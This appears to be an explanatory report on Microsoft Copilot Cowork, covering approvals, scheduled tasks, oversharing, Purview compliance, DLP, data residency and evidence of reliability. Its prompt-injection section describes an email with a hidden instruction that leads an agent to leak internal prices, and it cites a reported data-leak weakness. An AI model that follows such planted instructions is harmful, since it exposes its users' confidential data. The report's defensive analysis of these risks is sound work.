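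"Approve All" appears when several actions are waiting, and it approves them all at once. If Cowork proposes declining ten meetings, Ines can read the ten prompts and approve them together. This is safer than "Don't ask again", which also covers emails that Cowork hasn't written yet. But it is safer only if she reads the prompts, since one of the ten meetings may be with her boss.

### Every action, or only the sensitive ones?

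In its September overview, Microsoft tells users, "You approve each action before it happens." But in the June user guide and the Application card, it says that Cowork asks for approval only before sensitive actions.

The June description is more accurate. An agent that asked before every search would be tedious to use, and the overview's version can't be literally true because users can turn the prompts off.

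Cowork doesn't show the steps its background scripts take, so the Application card's statement that "Each action is visible in the conversation" can't apply to them.

Microsoft also claims that the approval system ensures "no irreversible action is taken without explicit human consent". This claim is too strong for anyone who has chosen "Don't ask again". If Ines chooses that option, she consents to a type of action, but she may never see the particular email that Cowork sends.

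Approvals also depend on people reading them. Someone who gets thirty prompts a day will probably start clicking "Send" out of habit.

### Tasks that run when nobody is watching

An approval lasts for only one conversation, and each run of a scheduled task creates a new conversation, so Ines's approval this Monday shouldn't count next Monday. According to Microsoft's instructions for new users, Copilot may request the approvals while the user is setting up the task, so that it can run unattended.

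Ines's Monday list of renewals carries little risk if Cowork only saves it to her OneDrive. If she also has Cowork email it to her team and approves that during setup, the email could go out every week without anyone reading it first. She could have Cowork send the list only to her, at least for the first month.

If a scheduled task reaches an action that Ines hasn't approved, it presumably waits for her with the status "Needs user input", so the list might not go out until she is back at her desk.

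Event-driven tasks are more restricted. By default, Cowork only drafts a reply and waits for approval. According to ilyagrebnov, users can loosen this default and "decide how much autonomy each trigger gets". The default is best for tasks that answer customers.

### Why files shared too widely matter more

Because Cowork has the same permissions as its user, a company doesn't have to build a new set of access rules for it.

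The existing rules are often too loose. Suppose a personnel manager at Ines's company saved a spreadsheet of salaries and planned job cuts on a SharePoint site two years ago. One colleague couldn't open it, so the manager shared it with the whole company and forgot about it. Ines has had access ever since but has never come across the file.

Now Ines asks Cowork for a page on the roles and experience of everyone who works on the Halden account. Cowork searches by meaning as well as by words, so it can find the spreadsheet, which lists Tomas and Ruth with their job titles. The finished page might mention that Tomas's job ends in March, and if Ines only skims it before she approves the email to the team, he would find out from the attachment.

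Cowork hasn't bypassed any permissions in this example. Ines always had access to the file, but in practice it was safe because nobody knew where to look. Copilot Chat can also find such a file, but Cowork can copy what it finds into new documents and send them to other people.

Wide permissions also help criminals. Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* warns that an intruder who takes over an employee's account could use Copilot to search everything that employee can open. Searching by hand would be much slower.

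According to IDM's *Copilot Gets Sensitive Data Guardrails in Purview*, a Gartner survey of IT leaders found that oversharing had caused 40% of organisations to delay Copilot by three months or more. The survey was about Copilot in general, but Cowork uses the same permissions.

The best solution is to find these files and restrict access to them. Microsoft's Data Security Posture Management tool checks for overshared data every week by default. A company would benefit from reviewing the results before it switches on Cowork, and starting with one department gives it time to fix the worst cases.

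### Records, labels and legal searches

The compliance tools in the June release are part of Microsoft Purview, a set of programs for protecting and supervising a company's data. The table is based mainly on the Purview documentation that Microsoft published for Cowork in June.

| Tool | What it does with Cowork |
|---|---|
| Audit log | Records requests and answers, the files Cowork used, and events such as a scheduled run or the start of a browser task |
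| Sensitivity labels | Show how confidential the sources are, and pass the most restrictive label on to new content |
| eDiscovery | Lets legal staff search conversations, scheduled prompts, files Cowork created and files users uploaded |
| Retention rules | Keep or delete Cowork material according to the company's policy, from 22 June |
| Insider Risk Management | Looks for risky use, including prompt injection attacks and access to protected material |
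| Communication Compliance | Looks for harassment, threats and the sharing of sensitive information in requests and answers |

Most of these tools help a company find out what happened but don't prevent it. If Ines emails the page about Tomas, an investigator can find her conversation and the document, and the audit log should record that Cowork used the spreadsheet, but these tools can't get the email back.

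Labels can help earlier. If the personnel manager had marked the spreadsheet "Highly Confidential", a Word document that Cowork based on it would get the same label. Ines would probably wonder why a simple page about her team was highly confidential. But she could lower the label, and if nobody had labelled the spreadsheet, the page would inherit none.

Microsoft says that labels carry over to new content in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook. It doesn't mention Excel, so a finance department that has Cowork build workbooks should test whether labels carry over there too.

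A label can also encrypt a file, and Microsoft's documents conflict on whether Cowork can read encrypted files. The Purview documentation says that AI apps can return encrypted data if the user has the right both to view it and to extract it. Microsoft's Cowork help page says the agent can't read encrypted files, even if the user has access. A company shouldn't rely on encryption alone to keep Cowork out of a file, and Ines shouldn't count on Cowork being able to read an encrypted contract. A test with a harmless encrypted file would settle the question.

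In June, Cowork conversations appeared in Purview's activity explorer but not in its dashboard for apps and agents, so an administrator who checked only the dashboard could have concluded that nobody was using Cowork.

Employees' requests to Cowork aren't private. Microsoft stores the text of their conversations in their mailboxes, where their employer's legal staff can search it, so it is sensible to write to Cowork as if writing a work email.

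### Has data loss prevention arrived?

Data loss prevention (DLP) works through rules that a company writes. Unlike an audit log, a DLP rule can block an action before it happens.

Microsoft already supported data loss prevention (DLP) for ordinary Copilot in May, but Cowork came out in June without it. A company that used DLP rules to keep certain files out of Copilot couldn't rely on them in Cowork.

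On its product roadmap in September, Microsoft (2026) planned to preview data loss prevention (DLP) for Cowork that month and make it generally available in October. It seems to have come close to that schedule. On 9 November, Hoitingh (2026), an information security specialist, reported in the monthly review *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* that Copilot's DLP policies now covered Cowork. Hoitingh lists the change only as "updated", so it is less clear whether Microsoft considers the release finished.

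A DLP policy can do three things in Cowork:

- **Keep labelled files and emails out.** Cowork can't use a file with a label the company has chosen, even if the user could open it.
- **Block sensitive requests.** If Ines types a customer's credit card number, Cowork doesn't answer.
- **Block web searches.** Cowork can't search the web when a request contains sensitive data.

An administrator can't choose both of the last two in the same policy, so a company that wants both presumably needs two policies.

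The first of these could have prevented the accident with the spreadsheet. If the manager had labelled it "Highly Confidential" and a policy had excluded that label, Cowork would have written the page without using the file.

Existing Copilot policies now apply to Cowork, and Hoitingh advises companies to check how this affects users before they expand. A task that worked in September might now leave out a source that a policy excludes, so if a familiar document is missing from Ines's briefing, data loss prevention (DLP) is one possible reason.

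The first of two large gaps is unlabelled files. If the manager never labelled the spreadsheet, a rule based on labels doesn't protect it. Microsoft plans a control that would also exclude unlabelled files and emails that Purview has already classified as sensitive. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026), published on 3 December, gives an estimated date of January 2027 for both the control's preview and its general release.

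The other gap is that DLP checks what Ines types but doesn't scan files she uploads with her request. It could block a credit card number in her message and miss the same number in an attached workbook. In a second review, *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (2026), Hoitingh wrote on 1 December that uploaded and linked files would remain unscanned until Microsoft releases a preview it has announced. Most of the Purview features from the Ignite conference should reach preview in January. These are plans, so a company that handles medical or financial records shouldn't treat either gap as closed until it has tested the new controls.

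### Where the data goes

Microsoft tells customers on its product page that their data stays in their tenant, and it says in the Application card, "Your organizational data remains within Microsoft 365". But when Cowork uses a Claude model, Anthropic processes data as Microsoft's subprocessor.

These statements are compatible if the first two are about storage. Ines's emails and workbook stay where they are, but Claude has to receive the parts it needs to write her slides. A customer could easily read "stays in your tenant" as a promise that no other company handles the data, but that would be wrong when Cowork uses Claude.

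Anthropic works for Microsoft under contract as a subprocessor, and the customer's agreement is still with Microsoft. Microsoft says the underlying AI models aren't trained on customers' requests, Cowork's answers or the Microsoft 365 data it uses.

Microsoft runs some other models itself and promises that, for these, "no data leaves Microsoft". One is GPT 5.5, which OpenAI made but Microsoft hosts on Azure. According to ilyagrebnov, this also puts GPT 5.5 under the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to store and process European customers' data within the region.

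Microsoft gave European customers different settings because of this difference. During the preview, it turned Anthropic on by default as a subprocessor but left Cowork off for tenants in the European Union "due to EU Data Boundary requirements", so an administrator had to enable Cowork. European customers still have to opt in to use Anthropic's models.

It is unclear whether Microsoft has since brought Claude in Cowork inside the boundary. Until Microsoft confirms that it has, a European company should assume that turning on Claude may allow processing outside the region. This could break a promise the company has made to its customers, even if it is legal. If Ines's company has told Halden that it processes all of Halden's data in the EU, someone should check where Claude would process that data before she uses it for the renewal.

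A company that wants to avoid the problem can turn off Anthropic's models and use OpenAI's. It should do this in the admin center, because otherwise Cowork could pick Claude for part of a task when set to Auto. It should also ask Microsoft whether the newer GPT models come with the same EU commitment as GPT 5.5. The disadvantage is having fewer models to choose from. Microsoft preferred Claude for slides in June, so Ines might notice the difference in her decks.

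If Cowork uses a plugin to add information to another company's system, that company receives the data whichever AI model Cowork is running on. An administrator should therefore check what each plugin can read and change before allowing it.

### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an AI reads, such as an email or a web page. The AI may follow it against its user's wishes because it receives both the user's request and the material as text, and it can't always tell which parts are instructions from its user.

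Suppose a long email from outside the company contains an instruction for AI assistants to include internal prices in their reply. Ines might never notice it, but Cowork reads the whole thread. If Cowork follows the instruction, the draft reply could reveal the lowest price her company would accept.

Cowork is exposed to this because it reads material from strangers, has access to confidential files and can send messages. If someone tricks a chatbot, it may give Ines a bad answer, which she can ignore, but Cowork may try to act on the attacker's instruction.

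The approval step is a good defence here because Ines can see the prices in the draft and cancel it. It is much weaker if she has chosen "Don't ask again" or approved the action in advance. Event-driven tasks need particular care because a stranger's email can both start the task and supply the text that Cowork reads. Limiting the task to known senders reduces the risk, but someone could still take over a known sender's account.

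The security firm PromptArmor reported in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker* (2026) that attackers could make Cowork leak data. The firm reported the weakness to Microsoft in June, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated it.

Cowork also filters out harmful content, and Microsoft says it tested whether people could manipulate the agent into unauthorised actions. Insider Risk Management can flag injection attempts for the company's security staff. None of these defences can guarantee that Cowork will ignore every hidden instruction.

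Companies may also want to keep outside emails away from the AI altogether. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a preview of a control for this, which is off by default. Microsoft planned to roll it out from June to August 2026, according to its notice *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*. The notice mentions only Copilot and Copilot Chat, so the control may not work in Cowork.

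Even if it does, many people couldn't use it for their ordinary work. Ines needs the emails from Halden's purchasing manager to prepare for Thursday, and those come from outside her company.

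## How well does it do difficult work?

Copilot Cowork can finish some long and complicated jobs, and a few users have described good results. It is unknown how often it gets such jobs right, because Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a success rate and no one else seems to have run a controlled test.

In June Microsoft said that Cowork handles "complex, long-running, multi-tool tasks", and Moore's headline promised help with "even the trickiest work tasks". Jobs can be difficult for different reasons. Comparing thousands of files takes a long time, though each comparison may be easy. In Ines's deck, the steps depend on each other, so a wrong usage figure also makes the pricing slide wrong. Deciding how much more Halden Foods would pay takes judgement, and no file contains the answer. An agent that compares files well could still be bad at making that decision.

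### Microsoft's customer stories

In its June announcement, Microsoft gave three examples from unnamed preview customers. One team used Cowork to compare nearly four thousand files across two versions of a product, which Microsoft says would otherwise have taken weeks. A sales lead asked about a stalled pipeline and got a ranked list of deals at risk, with the lapsed follow-up on each, in a morning instead of a week. An engineering team taught Cowork to edit spreadsheets of batch jobs (programs that run automatically in a set order) and to draw a chart of the jobs' dependencies after every change.

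Microsoft doesn't give an error rate, the time people spent checking the results or the cost for any of these jobs. The customers were also using a free preview, so they didn't have to decide whether the results were worth paying for.

Even if Cowork had judged 99% of the 4,000 files correctly in the file comparison, it would have got 40 wrong. The team could have checked a random sample, but even if 100 sampled files were all correct, more than 100 of the rest could still be wrong. To be fairly sure that fewer than ten were wrong, the team would have to check about 1,000 files. At five minutes each, that would take two working weeks, which is a large part of the time Cowork saved.

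Microsoft doesn't say how Cowork compared the files. If it wrote a script to do it, an engineer could check the work much faster. A script applies the same rule to every file, so the engineer could test the rule instead of a thousand results.

The sales lead's list was easier to check, because opening an email thread shows whether a customer is still waiting for a reply. Deals that Cowork left out are harder to find. The lead would have to go through the rest of the pipeline by hand, which is most of the work Cowork was supposed to save.

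The spreadsheet story is the best sign of reliability, because the team used Cowork for the same job repeatedly. Microsoft says Cowork learned to make the edits "safely", but doesn't say how many went wrong or whether an engineer still checks each one. A mistake could cause serious problems if it made a program start before its data was ready.

Microsoft's examples from November are less specific, describing types of work without particular cases or figures. In them, finance teams turn forecasts from several workbooks into a "board-ready" memo, and legal teams check agreements against their company's rules.

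The June stories show that people outside Microsoft gave Cowork large jobs and found the results useful. But Microsoft picked the stories from a preview that more than half of the Fortune 500 had joined, and the company had no reason to pick failures.

### What the adoption figures show

Microsoft said that "nearly 80% of the Fortune 500" were using Cowork by 17 November, including AMD, BlackRock, Blackstone, Chevron and Lilly. That is about 400 companies, compared with more than 250 in June.

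The increase is a good sign for Microsoft, especially as companies now have to pay. But Microsoft doesn't say how much a company has to use Cowork to be counted, so the 400 companies could have 20,000 users in total, at 50 each, or two million, at 5,000 each.

It also doesn't show what people use Cowork for, so a company whose staff only tidy their inboxes with it counts the same as one that uses it to prepare its annual budget.

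Microsoft's financial reports don't establish how well Cowork does difficult work, or even how many people use it. In its earnings call on 29 July, Microsoft (2026) reported more than 30 million paid Microsoft 365 Copilot licences. Nadella said only that "thousands of customers" were already paying for and actively using Cowork. These customers are presumably organisations, so the number of people using it could be almost anything up to the number of licences.

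Microsoft disclosed even less about Cowork on its October call. The Q1 results covered July to September, the first full quarter of billing, but Nadella gave no user or revenue figure for Cowork alone, according to *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He said "automated tasks" in Copilot had nearly doubled since July. Cowork probably accounts for some of these, but he didn't define the term. July may also have been a low starting point, because preview users whose employers hadn't set up billing lost access on July 1.

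Millward (2026) noted in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that Microsoft gave no new user numbers for Copilot as a whole either. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said the contribution from usage-based products came mainly from GitHub Copilot, the company's coding assistant. She expected customers outside coding to move to usage-based payment more slowly. Cowork was therefore probably still a small source of revenue in the autumn.

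Microsoft also says that Cowork has one of the highest satisfaction scores of any Copilot product and that its engagement is approaching that of Teams and Outlook, but it gives no numbers for either claim. A high rank among Copilot products could still mean a mediocre score, and people who gave up on Cowork early may not have rated it.

Satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy. If Ines's deck looks good but contains last year's prices, she might give it a thumbs up and only later learn about the mistake from Halden's purchasing manager.

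Nadella also said on the July call that a trial at NHS England, the English health service, had shown an average saving of 43 minutes per employee per day. That trial was of Copilot, and he didn't connect the result to Cowork, so the figure could easily mislead people who are considering Cowork.

### What Microsoft tested

According to the Application card, Microsoft tested Cowork on tasks like those its customers do, including multi-step tasks, document creation, emails, scheduling and typical business situations. The table shows the main qualities Microsoft looked for.

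| Quality | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Task completion | Cowork skips a step or finishes only part of the job |
| Action accuracy | An email goes to the wrong person, or a meeting has the wrong date |
| Relevance | The result doesn't match what the user wanted |
| Groundedness | A document contains a claim that the sources don't support |
| Consistency | Cowork handles one version of a task well and a similar version badly |
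| Resistance to manipulation | Someone tricks Cowork into acting without approval or emailing an unintended recipient |

These are sensible things to test, because if Cowork sends a deck to the wrong Ruth, it is little use to Ines even if the figures are right.

AI models did much of the scoring. In a test based on Ines's task, a judge model might receive her request, the text of the deck and a list of requirements, such as "the usage figures match the workbook", and then grade the deck on each requirement. (This example is invented, as the card contains no sample tests.) Scoring with AI models lets a company rerun many tests whenever it changes the product.

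Judge models are less dependable when a requirement is hard to check. A program can compare an email address with the correct one, but whether a slide explains the price options well is a matter of opinion. A judge model can also overlook the same mistake as the model it is grading. Microsoft says it refined its tests to match human judgements better, but it doesn't report how often the judge models agreed with people.

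The tests were also text-based. They may have missed faults that Ines would see immediately, such as a chart that covers the slide's title.

Microsoft says it measured task completion in these evaluations but doesn't give any scores. Readers therefore can't tell what share of the tasks Cowork completed, or whether it did worse on the long ones.

Old scores would now be of limited use because Cowork's models have changed. The card names Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, but Microsoft had already moved to Opus 4.8 by the June release. For customers to know how well the current version works, Microsoft would have to repeat the tests as it adds models and publish the results by date.

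The safety tests did not prevent every problem either, as the data leak that PromptArmor reported shows.

### Promises and warnings

Microsoft advertises Cowork for the same kind of work that its warnings about Cowork cover. The table compares Microsoft's June announcement and product page with the Application card and Microsoft's August instructions for personal accounts.

| Promise | Warning |
|---|---|
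| Cowork returns a completed result and not just a draft | Users should treat documents, emails and messages as drafts |
| Cowork runs complex tasks from start to finish | Complex tasks with many dependencies "might not always complete as expected" |
| Tasks keep running when the laptop is off | Users should monitor progress, and pause or cancel when needed |
| Cowork delivers "finished artifacts" | Copilot may make mistakes, and the user is responsible for what it does |

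Microsoft's product page describes the finished items as "ready for review", which is a fair summary of what users get. In its instructions for personal accounts, Microsoft asks people to check results especially closely when a task involves payments, personal information, messages to others, or changes to accounts or files. Such tasks account for much of the difference between Cowork and a chatbot.

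Most AI products come with cautious warnings, so Cowork's don't prove that it fails often. The warning about dependencies is still worth taking seriously, because small risks add up over a long task. If every step had a 99% chance of being right and one mistake spoiled the result, Cowork would get a five-step task right 95% of the time, but a 30-step task only 74% of the time. The real odds may be better, since an agent can notice a mistake and correct it.

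Microsoft says Cowork isn't intended for work that needs guaranteed accuracy without human review, such as legal filings and medical decisions. A legal team can still have Cowork compare contracts with the company's rules, as in Microsoft's November example, but a lawyer has to check the result. For a long contract, that check may take most of the time the whole job used to take.

### What users found when they tried it

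One of the most useful user accounts, from November, is *Copilot Chat vs Copilot Cowork* (Lean, 2026), which describes using Cowork to build a 20-slide deck for a conference talk about old operating systems. Lean gave it the colours, fonts, images, tone, storyline and key message for each slide. Cowork turned these notes into titles and short points, designed the slides and added transitions.

Lean then asked for changes several times and went through every slide before the talk. By Lean's own estimate, the work took a few hours instead of the days the design would normally have taken. The post doesn't include the cost in credits.

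Cowork had a lot of help with this deck because Lean had already decided what the talk would say. The test shows that Cowork can take over slow design work from someone who knows what they want, but it is much weaker evidence of how Cowork would do if Ines asked it to work out the best offer for Halden.

In futurework.blog's browser test, Cowork built a small AI agent. This was harder in a different way, because Cowork had to navigate a website. It had a full specification, and building the agent used fewer than 1,000 credits, or less than $10. The post doesn't include the number of repeat runs that failed, so a success rate can't be calculated.

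Cowork completed the task, but the tester thought it would be better, cheaper and faster for people to learn to use the website themselves. That seems right for a form someone fills in often, so a task that Cowork completes in a demonstration may still not be worth giving to it at work.

Both authors chose their own tasks, and neither set out to measure errors. Their posts are still more informative than Microsoft's stories because they describe what went into each task and how much human work remained.

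A much harsher review appears to cover Copilot's separate agents for research and analysis, so it isn't good evidence against Cowork. The reviewer got no useful results and wasted time on troubleshooting, according to a summary Borg 386 reposted on a Windows forum in *I paid Microsoft's premium Copilot agents to do my work*.

No measured results from a customer trial of Cowork seem to be public. They would be more useful than another demonstration, because customers have the ordinary files, old price lists and vague requests that demonstrations usually leave out.

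### A benchmark of long editing jobs

Microsoft's own researchers have found a serious weakness in AI models that do long editing jobs. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 language models in April on DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that simulates long jobs in which a user has a model edit documents repeatedly. The documents come from 52 professional fields, including programming, crystallography and music notation.

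Even the leading models in the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, had corrupted 25% of the documents' content on average by the end of the long jobs. The other models did worse. Laban and colleagues conclude that current language models are "unreliable delegates".

Damage on that scale can come from a small error rate. In a hypothetical job with 20 edits, if each edit spoiled just 1.4% of the content that was still correct, about a quarter of the document would end up wrong. The damage in the experiment was less evenly spread, because the models occasionally made severe errors without any sign that something had gone wrong. A document could look fine after several edits and then be badly damaged by the next one.

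This matters for anyone who improves a document through repeated requests, as Lean did. Suppose Ines asks for six changes to her deck. While making the last one, Cowork might alter a usage figure on slide four that was correct in the first version. If she checks only the slide she asked it to change, she will miss the error. Checking every slide at the end, as Lean does, is a good defence. Ines could also keep the first version and compare it with the final one.

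The 25% figure isn't Cowork's error rate. Cowork already ran on a newer Claude model in June, and Microsoft has added others since. Models have improved quickly during 2026, so the latest ones would probably do better on the same test.

The same model could do better or worse in Cowork than in a benchmark, because the software around it also affects the results. A model that rewrites a whole document can change any part of it, while a tool that edits one cell of a workbook leaves the other cells unchanged. Cowork's tools and skills could therefore prevent some of the damage. But Cowork also has to find the right documents first, and it can make mistakes at that step.

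DELEGATE-52 also differs from ordinary office work. It uses only text and includes tasks that few people at Ines's company do, such as editing crystal structures or sheet music. To learn how Cowork performs, someone would have to run Cowork itself on this kind of task, with its usual tools and current models.

### A test that would settle the question

A good test would compare people who use Cowork with people who do the same work without it. Several companies could supply 400 real, difficult tasks from their employees' work, such as contract renewals, budget reviews and comparisons of long documents. Before the test, specialists would list what a correct result must contain and which mistakes would be serious.

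The organisers would then randomly assign half of the jobs to employees with Cowork and the other half to employees with their usual tools, including Copilot Chat. Chat belongs in the comparison because a company with Copilot licences already has it and pays extra for Cowork.

With 200 jobs in each group, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10% in the share of jobs with serious errors. It would need more jobs to detect a smaller difference reliably. Microsoft's cost comparison with Claude Cowork used only 12 prompts, so grading those results for quality would have been useful but not enough to detect a difference of this size reliably.

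Experts would grade the finished work without knowing who had used Cowork. They should also grade Cowork's first version of each job, before anyone corrected it. If the first versions had many errors but the final ones were good, Cowork would be helpful, but people would need to check its work.

The organisers would have to count all the time people spent, including writing the request, answering Cowork's questions, checking the result and fixing it. They would also record the credits each job used. They would have to count jobs that Cowork never finished as failures, or the results would look too good.

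Some of the jobs should contain problems common in real offices, such as an outdated price list or a missing figure. Cowork should repeat some jobs several times, since a single success may be luck. The organisers would also need to report the models and effort settings, so other people could tell when the results were out of date.

If employees with Cowork took less time in total and made no more serious errors than employees without it, Microsoft's claim would hold for the kinds of work tested. The claim might hold for comparing documents but not for budget reviews, so separate results for each kind of work would be more useful to a customer than one overall score.

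A single company could run a smaller version using past work. Ines's company knows which customers left last year, so it could give Cowork the emails and files from before each renewal and ask which customers were at risk of leaving. It would have to use a test account without access to later messages, because Cowork might find the answer in them. Twenty old renewals would be a reasonable start, but even if Cowork got all of them right, its true error rate could be as high as 14%.
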